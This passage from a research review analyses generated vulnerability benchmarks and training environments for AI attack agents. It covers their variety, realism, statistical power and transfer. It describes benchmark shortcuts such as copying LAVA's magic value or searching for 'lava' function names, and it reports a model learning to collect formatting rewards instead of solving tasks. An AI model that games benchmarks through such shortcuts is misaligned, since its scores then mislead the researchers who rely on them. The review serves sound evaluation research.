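Of VAST's 1,387 instances, 1,028 are copies of the other 359 with a different random seed. Those 359 include one instance for each of the 81 topics at each of its difficulty levels. Wan took 109 flaws as starting points for the services, drawing on 37,552 GitHub advisories, 334 ready-made Vulhub environments and XBOW's 104 challenges. One family of flaws, which lets users open other people's records, accounts for 15 of the 109 flaws and ten of the 81 topics.

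The columns count different things. A RangeBench chain is an ordered sequence of three known vulnerabilities, so two chains can share two of the three and still count as different. Jiang and colleagues filled 861 places in 287 chains with 213 vulnerabilities, so each appears about four times on average. When more combinations fit a network than RangeFactory can test, it prioritizes those that put a vulnerability in a position where it hasn't yet appeared. This spreads the repetition evenly over the library, and the finished chains use 89% of it.

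### The leaked key

VAST has 26 two-step chains, in which the first flaw gives the attacker something needed to exploit the second. In 11 of them (42%), the first flaw leaks a secret key, which the attacker uses to sign a sensitive request that the service would otherwise reject.

Wan noticed this and ruled that any further chain of this kind counts only as a surface variant. Later chains have to differ in the channel through which information leaks, in who trusts whom, or in how the protection fails. This stopped the pattern from spreading, but the eleven existing chains are still in the set. Counting them as one family reduces the 72 families to 62.

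The agents' tools also reveal the pattern. In the main experiments, one of the two tools exists only to compute this kind of signature, so an agent could reasonably conclude that leaked keys are worth looking for.

Two of the extension topics that Wan kept after reading their code have different family names but use almost the same attack. One story is about entering a company's internal network and the other about controlling a machine in a cluster. In both, the service reveals a secret in an ordinary listing, and the attacker sends it to a second local server, which checks that it matches. One server expects the secret in the request body and the other in a header. Both topics also resemble the leaked-key chains, except that the attacker sends the secret itself instead of signing with it. Counting these two topics and the leaked-key chains, thirteen in all, as one idea would give 60 families.

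The number of templates in a set of generated vulnerabilities depends on how abstractly one describes them. At a high enough level, every attack consists of getting a program to trust something it shouldn't. For testing agents, it is most useful to count two vulnerabilities as the same template when solving one makes the other easy.

### LAVA and its magic value

Generated flaws had this problem long before language models wrote them. LAVA, which Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016, plants memory errors in C and C++ programs to test tools that look for bugs. *Chaff Bugs* (2018), a later project that builds on LAVA, and *EvilCoder* (2020), which takes a different approach to planting bugs, describe how it works:

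1. LAVA runs the program on sample files and follows the input bytes through it, looking for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses.
2. It picks an attack point, a later place in the same run where a memory access could go wrong.
3. It adds code that saves the unused bytes in a global variable.
4. At the attack point, it adds code that compares the saved value with a chosen number, the magic value. If they match, the program reads or writes beyond the end of a buffer.

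LAVA chooses both the bytes and the number, so every bug comes with a PoV, a file that triggers it. CyberForge's agents have to search for a PoV and usually fail to find one.

Suppose that an image format has a four-byte comment field which a viewer reads and ignores. LAVA plants a bug in the viewer that makes it crash on one value of this field and work normally on all others. A fuzzer that fills the field at random has a one in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of hitting that value, so the bug looks very hard to find. According to *EvilCoder*, LAVA's developers found that the best fuzzers of the time missed some of the planted bugs, as did symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that reach a given line.

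However, the only hard part of triggering the bug is passing one comparison. A fuzzer that records both sides of each comparison will record four bytes of its own input on one side and the magic value on the other. It can copy the magic value into the file and trigger the bug on the next run, without any information about image formats or memory. The same trick works on every other bug with that guard. An agent with access to the source code has an even easier shortcut, because a text search for "lava" finds all the functions that LAVA inserts, whose names begin with that word.

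*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes the bugs in two generated sets, LAVA-M and Rode0day, as structurally similar. LAVA generated the bugs in LAVA-M, and the Rode0day bugs come from a recurring bug-finding contest whose generator grew out of LAVA.

A benchmark that repeats a few kinds of bug can still produce low scores. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) reports running two static analysers, which look for bugs in source code without running it, on 69 copies of a small Unix program. Each copy contained one LAVA bug. CSA printed 41 to 51 warnings per copy and Infer printed 16 to 18, but none concerned a planted bug. The researchers weren't surprised, since LAVA makes very few kinds of bug and its design favours testing fuzzers.

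A set built from one template can therefore make a type of tool look excellent or useless, depending on how well the tool suits that template. Each tool also got the same result on all 69 programs, so the researchers would have learned almost as much by testing on just one.

Later designs, such as *EvilCoder* and the fuzzer-guided pipeline in *CyberForge*, try to make planted flaws less conspicuous by turning safe code into vulnerable code instead of adding new code. This removes the tell-tale comparison but leaves a subtler pattern, because the planted flaw is always a weakened check that a known test harness can reach. An agent could learn to read the checks near input-handling code first. That is also a sensible way to look for real memory errors, so it is hard to tell whether the agent has learned a shortcut or a skill.

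### When a model returns to the same idea

The counts from unix-ctf come closest to showing how often a language model repeats itself. Its 656 working pairs of scripts use 155 techniques, or about four pairs per technique. After the pipeline merged the closest copies, the median technique still had two variants, and one had 16.

These figures probably understate how often Claude Opus 4.7 would repeat itself if it had to think of a hiding place unaided 750 times. Bradway and colleagues told it which technique to use in each attempt, so the variety of the library partly reflects the variety of the requests.

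Asking for variety also changes some parts of a task more than others. Endless Terminals draws a random category and situation for every task, but Bradway and colleagues call the results shallow. They argue that an agent trained on such tasks repeatedly sees a few common commands for searching and processing text, and little of what else Unix can do. They were promoting a rival generator, but the criticism is plausible, because a prompt about an engineer with a log file changes the story more than it changes the solution.

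Validity tests can also add repetition. The easiest way to pass the plain-text search in unix-ctf is to encode the flag, and three of the six published examples do this with base64, although each covers a different operating system feature. The 89 faulty GraftyVul programs were a worse case of the same problem, because they all copied the secret into the new code.

A filter favours whatever passes it easily. Let *a* be the share of attempts that follow a certain pattern, *s* the share of those attempts that pass, and *t* the share of all other attempts that pass. In the finished set, the pattern's share is

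*as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*t*)

If a pattern makes up 10% of attempts and passes 60% of the time, while everything else passes 10% of the time, it will make up 40% of the finished set. The effect is largest for generators with a low yield, because a reliable pattern then has a big advantage over the average attempt. CyberForge keeps only 6.4% of its attempts. Its fuzzer-guided pipeline, which can confirm flaws with ready-made harnesses, produced 62% of the collection but covers only 15 of the 63 categories of weakness.

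CyberForge sets per-file limits, rotates among types of flaw, and removes duplicate proposals from its exploring agents, which gives some protection against repeated templates. Modelling new flaws on known CVEs should make them look familiar to a security specialist, but it also makes them likely to repeat past patterns.

### Measuring variety

**Text similarity.** Bradway and colleagues removed near-copies with a standard Python function that compares two texts. If the texts have *T* characters in total and the function can match *M* characters of one with characters of the other, their similarity is

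2*M* / *T*

Two scripts of 200 characters each with 170 matching characters have a similarity of 340/400, or 0.85, which is the threshold at which unix-ctf merges them. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it catches only copies with similar text. Keeping one pair of scripts per technique would have removed 501 of the 656 pairs. The text comparison removed 215 of these, or 43%. The other 286 repeated a technique in text different enough to avoid being merged.

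For flaws in large projects, the worse error is to mistake different flaws for copies. Changing one limit from 9 to 10 in a file of 10,000 characters leaves the file more than 99.9% identical to the original, so a comparison of whole files would treat all small flaws in that file as copies. Comparing only the edits doesn't solve this, because the same edit can expose a password in one program and only crash another.

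**Concentration and evenness.** These measures start from categories. Wan assigned VAST's 109 seed flaws to nine kinds of attack. Injection, where the attacker's input ends up being run as a command or query, is the largest with 34, and the other eight have between 6 and 13 each. If *p*ₖ is the share of flaws in category *k*, the concentration index is

*C* = Σ *p*ₖ²

*C* is the probability that two flaws drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same category. It would be 1 if every flaw were in the same category and 1/9, or 0.111, if all nine categories were equally common. VAST's value is 0.160. The inverse, 1/*C*, is the number of equally common categories that would give the same value, which is about 6.3 for VAST.

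Entropy evenness uses the same shares but gives less weight to the largest category. For *K* categories it is

*E* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ / ln *K*

The score ranges from 0, when everything is in one category, to 1, when all categories are equally common. VAST scores 0.925, which corresponds to about 7.6 equally common categories. Both 6.3 and 7.6 are valid because they measure variety in slightly different ways, but a single figure quoted to three decimal places suggests more precision than variety allows.

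Both measures also depend on how the categories are defined. VAST has separate categories for reaching another user's data and for gaining an administrator's powers. Merging them would lower the 6.3 to 5.4, even though the set would contain the same vulnerabilities. For the same reason, these measures can't be used to compare sets that have different categories. The approximate counts for unix-ctf's 16 areas give a concentration of about 0.08, half of VAST's, but mostly because Bradway and colleagues divided their library more finely.

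VAST's categories describe what a flaw is supposed to be, which may not match what the code does. The concentration was 0.153 and the evenness 0.932 before Wan withdrew the seven topics whose code didn't do what they claimed or whose checks had gaps, and both became slightly worse afterwards. The faulty topics had made the collection look more varied because a label counts towards variety whether or not the code behind it works.

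Flaws with the same mechanism can also fall under several categories. The family about opening other people's records has 15 seed flaws, more than any category except injection. Unless Wan filed all 15 under injection, the family spans at least two categories. The category for multi-step attacks has only ten seed flaws, so most of the 26 two-step chains must also be in other categories.

The part of a set that a researcher uses may be less varied than the whole. Wan's comparison of prompts covered ten topics from eight of the nine categories. It omitted injection, the largest category, because none of the remaining compiled topics belonged to it.

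**Distance between pieces of code.** A syntax tree represents a program by its grammatical structure, such as a loop that contains a comparison. Comparing trees ignores the names of variables and addresses, so it recognises a flaw that someone has merely moved from a bank to a hospital. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* is usually

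1 − *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. CyberForge uses both methods to find promising places for a flaw. The same methods could also measure variety, for example as the average distance between all pairs of flaws in a set.

Comparing syntax trees can miss an important difference, because two programs can have trees of the same shape and differ only in a constant, which may be the whole flaw. Embeddings reflect an application's subject matter as well as its logic, so a banking application and a hospital application with the same flaw may look far apart. Both methods also compare code, but what matters for an agent is whether the attacks differ.

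**Overlap of solutions.** A more direct approach is to compare what an agent has to do. If *A* is the set of steps that solve one instance and *B* the set that solve another, their overlap is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

that is, the number of shared steps divided by the number of different steps in both solutions together.

In VAST, the solutions to different topics overlap more as the difficulty level rises. At the lowest level the only step is using the flaw, so two topics with different flaws have an overlap of 0. At the third level there are three steps, and the first two are the same for every compiled topic, so two topics share two of four distinct steps, an overlap of 0.5. At the top level five of the six steps are the same, and the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. The flaws still differ as much as at the lowest level, but the solutions are mostly the same, which is why a single written guide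 could help on all ten topics.

This measure needs recorded solutions, and the result depends on how finely each step is described. If every action is described as "send a web request", all of VAST counts as one challenge. It is also safer to use solutions that agents found, because agents don't always follow the reference exploit. This is still the best of these measures for agent research, because it comes closest to testing whether someone who can solve one instance can solve the next.

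Language models that grade tasks one at a time can't detect repetition across tasks, so their scores are no substitute for comparing the tasks with each other. The three that compared unix-ctf with the reproduction of Endless Terminals also rated the variety of tools, giving 3.4 and 2.9 out of 5 respectively, but they scored each task separately.

### How many independent tests remain

VAST's instances are worth only 72 independent tests if an agent solves either all of a family or none of it, but outcomes need not be that uniform. Suppose that each family has *m* instances and that outcomes within a family have a correlation of *r*, which is 1 in that extreme case and 0 if solving one instance reveals nothing about the others. A set of *n* instances then gives as much information about an agent's average score as this number of independent tests:

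*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

VAST has 1,387 instances in 72 families, or about 19.3 per family. If we assume *r* is 0.5, the denominator is 10.1, so the instances are equivalent to about 137 independent tests. A 50% score then has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points if we treat all the instances as independent.

Generating more variants of the same families adds few independent tests. As *m* grows, the formula approaches the number of families divided by *r*, which is 144 here, so even a million variants of the 72 families would be equivalent to at most 144 independent tests. On the same assumption, the 359 basic instances are equivalent to about 120 independent tests, and the 1,028 copies with new random seeds add only 17 more, or about one for every 60 copies. One instance from a new family would add about as much as 60 of those copies.

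The assumed value of *r* matters a great deal, and Wan's published results provide a rough check on it. The estimates below compare how much success varied between groups with how much it varied within them. In the first two rows, each group is one of the ten compiled topics. In the last two, each group is one of six targets that Wan built separately from the main set.

| Results | Solved | Estimated *r* | Independent tests in VAST at that *r* |
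|---|---|---|---|
| Ten topics, no guide | 12 of 90 | 0.03 | about 900 |
| Ten topics, with the written guide | 76 of 90 | 0.56 | about 120 |
| Six other targets | 88 of 126 | 0.45 | about 150 |
| Six other targets, after one hint | 106 of 126 | 0.08 | about 560 |

An *r* of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for some experiments and far too high for others. With the guide, 12 of the 14 failures were on two of the ten topics, so the outcome depended largely on the topic. Without the guide, the few successes were spread over six topics. Among the six other targets, a single detail had a large effect on *r*. One target required the models to guess the name of a hidden software module, and they failed all 18 attempts. When Wan disclosed the name in a further 18 attempts, they solved every one, and substituting those results lowers *r* from 0.45 to 0.08.

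These estimates come from only six or ten groups and pool the attempts of three models, so the exact values aren't very reliable. They do show that *r* depends on the agents, the instructions they get, and how close the tasks are to the limit of their ability, so a developer can't measure it once for a generated set and assume it will stay the same.

The formula also assumes that families are equally large. If VAST's variants are spread evenly over the relevant topics, the family about other people's records has about 110 instances, roughly six times the average of the rest. For unequal families, *m* should be the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of instances. That raises *m* from 19 to about 25 and lowers the number of independent tests from 137 to roughly 105. Averaging within each family and then across families would keep the largest one from dominating the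 score.

Researchers can avoid estimating *r* by treating families as the unit of analysis. Wan did this when comparing prompts. For the model GLM-5.3, the guide turned 23 failures into successes and no successes into failures. Treating the instances as independent gives a *p*-value of about 0.0000002. Counting each of the ten topics once gives 0.002, which is much weaker evidence but still convincing. Wan adds that the ten topics share the same procedure, so they are not a random sample of possible workflows.

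The 8-point margin of error that Jiang and colleagues give for success rates on RangeBench rests on the same precaution. The formula is

√(ln(2/*α*) / 2*G*)

where *G* is the number of independent groups and *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Here the groups are the 287 chains. With 1,148 supposedly independent ranges, the margin would have been 4 points. The wider margin holds however strongly the four versions of a chain are correlated. It still treats the chains as independent of one another, although they reuse the same 213 vulnerabilities, so a model that can't exploit one of these will typically fail in about four chains at once.

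## How closely do generated environments resemble real ones?

A set of vulnerabilities can be varied and still look nothing like what attackers find in ordinary software. A generator can also get one part right and another wrong. CyberForge, for example, puts invented flaws into real programs, while many of VAST's flaws come from CVEs but run in small services built for them. It therefore helps to check four kinds of realism separately:

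| What should be realistic | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The flaw | Compare planted flaws with natural ones |
| The surrounding code and data | Compare the host with software in everyday use |
| The work needed to find the flaw | Vary the information that agents receive and see what stops them |
| The agents' relative performance | Run the same agents on generated and natural flaws and compare the results |

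If agents ranked the same on generated and natural flaws, someone who only wants to rank agents could skip the other checks. But comparing performance on both takes the most work, and researchers more often report the easier checks.

### Planted flaws and real patches

Planting a flaw is the reverse of repairing one, so planted edits ought to look like real security patches run backwards. *CyberForge* compares its 1,034 flaws with 300 patches from SEC-bench, a collection of natural vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. It looks at the shape of each edit, such as how many functions it changes, and measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

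*D* = maxₓ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of planted edits that change at most *x* functions, and *G*(*x*) is the corresponding share of real patches. *D* is the largest gap between the two shares at any *x*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Real patches from different sources differ from each other, so no fixed value of *D* separates realistic edits from artificial ones. CyberForge therefore splits the SEC-bench patches by source, with 200 in one group and 100 in the other, and uses the distance between the groups as a noise floor. If planted edits are no further from real patches than the two groups are from each other, the distance is not evidence that the edits are artificial.

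| Feature of the edit | Planted against real | Real against real (noise floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions changed | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Files changed | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Separate blocks of changed lines | 0.243 | 0.205 |

CyberForge compared the numbers of functions, changed lines and added lines. Only the distance for the number of functions falls below the floor, and it is the only one of the three distances that the paper's main text reports.

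About 99% of the planted edits change a single file, and the distance of 0.123 implies that about 87% of the real patches do. 91% of the planted edits form one block of changed lines, compared with somewhere between 67% and 76% of the real patches. The planted edits are tidier, but this doesn't necessarily make the flaws less realistic, because developers sometimes bundle unrelated changes with a security repair, as Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) note in *GraftyVul*.

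The noise floor is also less solid than it looks, because it rests on few patches. If two samples of sizes *n* and *m* come from the same population, chance produces a distance above

1.36 √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

at most about 5% of the time. For groups of 200 and 100 patches this limit is 0.17, so chance could account for most of the 0.190 floor. For 1,034 planted edits and 300 real ones it is 0.09, and the measured 0.165 is well above that. The planted edits do differ from real patches in the number of functions they change, even though the distance is below the floor.

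CyberForge's fuzzer-guided pipeline is also designed to produce small, local edits, so some of the resemblance is built in. Edit size doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw, what the attacker would gain, or how hard the flaw would be to notice. For example, changing one number in a length check is the same size of edit as changing one in a colour setting. These measures also don't capture variety, since a collection that repeated a single mistake in 1,034 places could match the real patches on all of them.

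A stricter check would be to show security specialists a mix of planted and natural flaws from the same projects, without the version history, and ask them to identify the planted ones. If they could do this from the style of the flaws, an agent could learn to do it too.

### Transplanted flaws and their sources

Every flaw in GraftyVul has a known source, so researchers can check whether the copy still resembles it. Software researchers call similar pieces of code clones and grade them from type 1 (exact copies) to type 4 (unrelated code that does the same thing). A flaw that is copied from a Python website to a Java support portal can only be a type 4 clone, and most clone detectors handle these badly because they compare code structure.

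Ram and colleagues compare descriptions of the flaws. A language model summarises each flaw's mechanism, the dangerous operation it leads to, and the program feature that contains the flaw. The researchers then convert each summary into an embedding and measure how close the embeddings are. Simple embeddings based on weighted word counts worked best.

The main result is an AUC of 0.939 for the summaries, compared with 0.797 for the best method that used the code itself. The AUC here is the probability that a transplanted flaw is more similar to its own source than two unrelated flaws are to each other, so chance would give 0.5. When the program had to pick the source from all the candidates, its first choice was right for 16% of the flaws, and the source was in its top ten for 47%. A random first choice would be right about 0.5% of the time. These figures are consistent with the high AUC,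 because if even 6% of the wrong candidates rank above the right one, that is about a dozen out of 200.

People could also recognise the sources of transplanted flaws. Two computer science students and an engineer from Nullify, the company that supplied the original findings, matched 42 flaws with ten possible sources. They were right 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 10% expected by chance.

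The copies clearly resemble their sources in some ways, but GraftyVul had already selected them for that resemblance. Its reviewing agent accepts a flaw only if the mechanism, the dangerous operation and the role of the feature match the source, and the summaries describe the same three things. Ram and colleagues also used only one model to write the summaries and didn't test other prompts.

A fake can also have a convincing description, and only manual inspection identified GraftyVul's 89 contrived programs. The sources are an imperfect standard too, because they are alerts from a tool that scans code without running it, and such tools raise false alarms.

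### The code and data around the flaw

Real systems are full of clutter unrelated to an attack, such as old features, forgotten accounts and old records. CyberForge uses real projects as hosts, so their code contains real clutter, but the agent sees them in a container set up for building and testing, without users or customer data. unix-ctf generates its clutter from templates, so an agent could learn to ignore it.

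Bradway and colleagues tried to measure task quality in the audit that gave unix-ctf about twice the average score of the Endless Terminals reproduction. Three judge models from different companies, gpt-5.4-nano, grok-4-20-reasoning and Kimi-K2.5, scored 439 unix-ctf tasks and 120 reproduced tasks from 1 to 5:

| What the judges scored | unix-ctf | Endless Terminals reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Richness of the input | 4.74 | 1.81 |
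| Non-trivial solution | 3.45 | 2.54 |
| Independence from exact formatting | 4.42 | 1.07 |
| Variety of tools | 3.44 | 2.85 |
| Discoverability | 3.05 | 1.12 |
| Average | 3.82 | 1.88 |

Input richness and independence from formatting account for about two thirds of the difference in the average. Unix-ctf is independent of formatting simply because it requires a flag as the answer.

The samples aren't comparable either. The unix-ctf tasks had passed all the pipeline's filters, whereas the reproduction's sample was its entire output, including the 99 tasks that failed. A fair comparison would use only the 21 that passed. Bradway and colleagues also designed and ran the audit themselves, although they excluded Anthropic's models from the panel because those models had helped write the unix-ctf tasks.

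They take the judges' agreement as confirmation that all three were measuring the same thing. The correlations between pairs of judges were 0.82, 0.83 and 0.93, but they calculated these over both sets together, and the large gap between the sets would produce a high correlation by itself. If two judges' scores were uncorrelated within each set and had a standard deviation of 0.4, their overall correlation would still be about 0.80, because both judges rate one set about two points higher than the other.

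Judges who follow the same grading guide can make the same mistake, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the scores are valid. None of the five scores measures realism either. Bradway and colleagues call log reading, among other scenarios, shallow, but it is much closer to most people's work with Unix than recovering a token from a file dated before 1970. To check realism, one would compare the generated containers with actual servers, for instance in their accounts, installed software and file ages.

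### The work needed to find the flaw

A generated environment can have a realistic flaw in a realistic program and still require different work from a real one. Wan's comparison of prompts tests this by changing what the agents know while keeping the flaws the same. Three models each attempted the same 30 instances under three conditions, for a total of 270 attempts of up to 40 turns each.

Wan tried a generic hint as well as the interface description alone and the guide to the full procedure. The hint included the location of the rules and a note that the models might need a special header, a record whose fields fit another record, or a draft made from their own records.

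| Information in the prompt | GLM-5.3 | Grok 4.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface description only | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 12 of 90 |
| Generic hint | 6 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 14 of 90 |
| Full procedure | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 76 of 90 |

Grok stopped without sending a request in 13 attempts with the description, 13 with the hint and seven with the full procedure. Without these attempts, the overall success rates are 16%, 18% and 92%, so working out the procedure still appears to be the main obstacle.

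Some of what the guide explains is specific to VAST. At the level that introduces the balancing record, the service withholds a reference needed for the attack if the agent creates any unbalanced record. An agent that experiments to discover this rule, as a good tester would, can therefore block its own attack.

Documentation also seemed to matter in a smaller pilot comparison. GLM solved none of 12 instances with the interface description alone. After Wan added seven entries naming the required fields, GLM solved four of the same 12.

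The clearest case of guessing is the separate target with the hidden module. The target uses Redis, a data store, to pass jobs to a background worker. All 18 attempts failed until Wan gave the models a list of the installed modules. In the failed attempts, the models logged in, queued jobs and read the results from two harmless modules, but none of the 67 names they tried for the privileged module was right. With the list, all 18 attempts succeeded within six turns, so the models had the skill to carry out the attack and had lacked only the name. VAST's main set forbids hidden entry points of this sort, but its procedures leave much to work out.

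Low scores on undocumented tasks may still be realistic. Companies don't publish the internal rules of their approval systems or lists of their worker modules, so attackers have to work them out. An agent that can exploit a flaw only after reading a guide would be much less dangerous than one that doesn't need a guide.

Attackers of real systems usually have more information about their targets. They can read the code a website sends to the browser, study a commercial product's manual, or install their own copy to experiment with. Real conventions are also widely shared, so knowing how one popular web framework names things helps on thousands of sites, whereas VAST's procedure comes from a single compiler.

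Results from Wan's six separate targets suggest that unfamiliar procedures are only part of the problem, because models can follow them when the service explains their mistakes. These targets don't use the shared procedure, and their responses are more helpful, for instance naming a missing header. Without any guide, the models succeeded in 38 of 54 attempts at the lowest difficulty and 36 of 54 with the extra procedure in place. Of the 98 attempts in which a service rejected at least one request, 61 still succeeded. The comparison with the main experiment is loose because the flaws and the agents' tools also differed.

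Skilled human testers could help settle what the main set measures. If they solved most of the instances with only the interface description, the models would have the information they need but be failing to use it. If the testers also failed, the low scores would mostly reflect guesswork. Wan could also give each topic different conventions, so that an agent had to work out a new procedure each time.

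### Agreement between generated and natural tests

The other checks can make it plausible that an agent's results on generated flaws will carry over to natural ones, but confirming it requires results on both. CyberForge, VAST and GraftyVul each provide limited evidence of this kind, but none makes a controlled comparison.

*CyberForge* had two models try to repair both planted and natural flaws, though its purpose was to collect training data, not to compare the two kinds of flaws. On the planted flaws, GPT-5.4-mini produced 1,194 successful recordings and Gemma 4 31B produced 880, or 74% as many. On 150 natural flaws from SEC-bench, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 74.0% of the time and Gemma 58.0%, or 78% as often. These ratios are close, but *CyberForge* doesn't report how many attempts produced the recordings, and Gemma had also created the planted flaws. With only two models, the rankings would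 agree half the time by chance.

The same two models also attempted PatchEval, a set of 230 natural flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python. Under the stricter of its two criteria, GPT-5.4-mini scored 13.0% and Gemma 12.2%. The models were thus less than one point apart on PatchEval, compared with 16 points on the other natural test. Comparing generated tests with natural ones therefore requires a baseline for how well two natural tests agree.

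Wan's results show how easily small tests can reorder similar models. With the full procedure in the prompt, GLM did best, followed by DeepSeek and then Grok. On the six separate targets the order was reversed, with 31 successes out of 42 for Grok, 29 for DeepSeek and 28 for GLM. Most of this difference is probably noise. Grok came last with the full procedure only because it never started seven of its attempts, and GLM and DeepSeek were one success apart on the six separate targets. Wan built both sets, so even a reliable reversal would show only that two artificial tests rank the models differently.

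GraftyVul is almost ideal for comparing generated flaws with real ones, because each transplanted flaw is paired with the original finding. Ram and colleagues used the transplanted flaws to test a repair tool that Nullify offers its customers. One repair stopped an attacker from reading files outside a folder but also stopped users from listing the folder itself. Another fixed a flaw in a database query but still let anyone read a table of secrets by requesting it by name. Ram and colleagues expect such failures to recur in customers' software. They could test this by also running the tool on the original findings, but they report results only for the copies.

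A study of agreement should give the same agents the same tools, budget and information on one set of tasks with generated flaws and two sets with natural flaws. The sets should match in programming language, type of weakness, project size and kind of task. Existing collections could supply many of these tasks. CyberForge plants flaws in projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz, and ARVO, a dataset that Ram and colleagues describe, rebuilds natural flaws found by the same service and includes the inputs that trigger them. The natural flaws should be newer than the agents' training data, because otherwise the agents may have memorized the repairs.

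The study would also need many agents. Three agents will finish in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six by chance. Even with ten agents, an observed correlation of 0.8 between their scores has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The agents should be fairly close in ability, because almost any two tests will rank a very strong model above a very weak one, and people choosing an agent are usually deciding between similar ones.

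The study should report success rates as well as rankings. If every agent scored 20 points higher on generated flaws than on natural ones, a company could still use the ranking to choose between agents, but the scores would overstate how well the agents could attack real software.

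## Do agents trained on generated environments improve on other tests?

Agents trained on generated environments usually do better on other tests, but the clearest gains are on tasks from the same generator, and part of the improvement comes from learning to use the tools. Random-Crypto, unix-ctf, CyberForge and VAST all trained open-weight models of modest size, most of them poor at these tasks to begin with, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

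### New tasks from the same generator

Muzsai and colleagues used Random-Crypto to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model could run Python code up to four times per puzzle. Training lasted about 250 RL steps, and in each step the model attempted four puzzles eight times each. They used only easy puzzles because the model rarely solved the harder ones and learned to collect the small rewards for correct formatting instead.

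The main measure was Pass@8, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. The trained model reached 88% on new puzzles, which is a large improvement whether the untrained model scored 35%, as the paper's introduction says, or 10%, as its tables imply. The paper does not make clear which puzzles the 88% covers. The text mentions the easy part of the test set, which has 16 to 18 puzzles, but two other versions of the model scored 90%, and no score on that many puzzles rounds to 90%.

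Pass@8 also makes an unreliable model look good. By the end of training, about 30% of the model's attempts succeeded. If all puzzles were equally hard, a model with that success rate would solve about 94% of them at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). The share of puzzles it solved in at least five of the eight attempts rose only from 2% to 24%.

The new puzzles mostly require familiar attacks with new keys. Bradway and colleagues set a harder test by keeping 15 of unix-ctf's 155 hiding techniques out of RL, then using each one to hide a flag in 15 new containers. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B with RL alone. Another first learned the tool format from 492 recordings of successful attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5, then went through RL. The untrained model found 26 of the 225 flags (11.6%), the RL-only version found 62 (27.6%), and the version that started with recordings found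 98 (43.6%).

These differences are too large to be chance variation in the test. However, each version comes from a single training run, and training included techniques related to some of the held-out ones, such as other compression formats. The 43.6% is harder to interpret than the 27.6% because Bradway and colleagues don't say whether the 492 recordings excluded the 15 held-out techniques. They print a Haiku recording that solves one of the 15, with the flag in an email header, but don't say whether it was among the 492. If the 492 included such recordings, the model had already seen solutions to part of the test. The 27.6% is therefore the safer estimate of how well the training carries over to unfamiliar techniques.

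### Why it matters where a gain falls

Wan trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of 60 recorded attacks, each set covering 37 families. One set contained only error-free attacks. In the other, 24 recordings showed the service rejecting a request because it lacked a header (a labelled line sent with a web request), and the agent then adding it. Wan trained three models on each set, using different random seeds, and tested them on 33 instances of five targets whose flaws were unrelated to the training families. Wan reports exactly where the successes occurred.

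| Version | Solved in each run, of 33 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 |
| Error-free recordings | 0, 0, 5 | 1.67 |
| Recordings with corrected errors | 6, 6, 2 | 4.67 |

All 19 successes were on one target, which accounts for six of the 33 instances. On this target, the agent has to go through one server to reach another on an isolated network.

The mean of 4.67 out of 33 (14%) came entirely from one target that the model could often solve, as it never solved the other four. If Wan had left that target out, every score would have been zero. If it had made up half of the test, the same models would have averaged 39%. The size of the gain thus depends on how many copies of that target the test contained, so 14% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would solve a new task.

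The models may have learned from the recordings how to send the right headers and credentials, which is mainly what the solved target requires. The other targets need something more specific, such as a disguised web address or a command hidden in a package installer's settings. The solved target is also easy, since three much stronger models succeeded in all 18 of their attempts at it.

It is less certain which training set was better, because the order reversed in the third run. Wan also had to shorten long recordings, which removed the final attack step from 25 of the error-free recordings and 37 of the mixed ones. The set with the higher mean therefore contained fewer complete attacks, which also suggests that the models mostly learned how to get a request accepted.

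### Tests that other people made

Muzsai and colleagues also tested their models on 120 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for school students. Most of these tasks aren't about cryptography, and 95 come with files that the agent couldn't handle well. The untrained model's Pass@8 was 7% according to the results table but 10% according to the text. Two versions trained with hints reached 18%. The version trained without hints reached only 8%, although it had been the most consistent on the generated puzzles.

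Bradway and colleagues found a similar reversal on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF tasks. The untrained model solved 23 tasks and the RL-only version solved 32. The version that started with recordings, which had scored 43.6% on the held-out techniques, also solved 23. The paper's summary gives the 43.6% and the 32 together, but no single model achieved both. Training reward was a misleading guide to performance on this test, since it peaked at 27.0 for the version that started with recordings and at 1.45 for the RL-only version.

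The RL-only version gained 17 tasks and lost eight, and the other version gained 11 and lost 11. Bradway and colleagues emphasise that training changed which tasks the model solves, but they don't report a second run of the untrained model, which would probably also solve a somewhat different set from the first. The RL-only version's net gain of nine could also be luck, since a split at least as uneven as 17 to eight would occur about 11% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

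The RL-only version's largest change was in forensics, where it went from solving one of 15 tasks to solving six. An improvement there is plausible because forensics tasks involve extracting information from files, much like unix-ctf. However, the gain is only five tasks, and forensics had the largest change of six categories, so some of the gain may be chance.

*CyberForge* trained models to repair vulnerabilities, not to attack them. Three sizes of Gemma 4 learned from recordings of successful repairs to CyberForge's planted flaws, made either by GPT-5.4-mini or by the largest Gemma model. The tests were the 150 natural C and C++ flaws from SEC-bench and the 230 flaws from PatchEval, which are in other programming languages:

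| Model trained | Source of recordings | SEC-bench, before and after | PatchEval, before and after |
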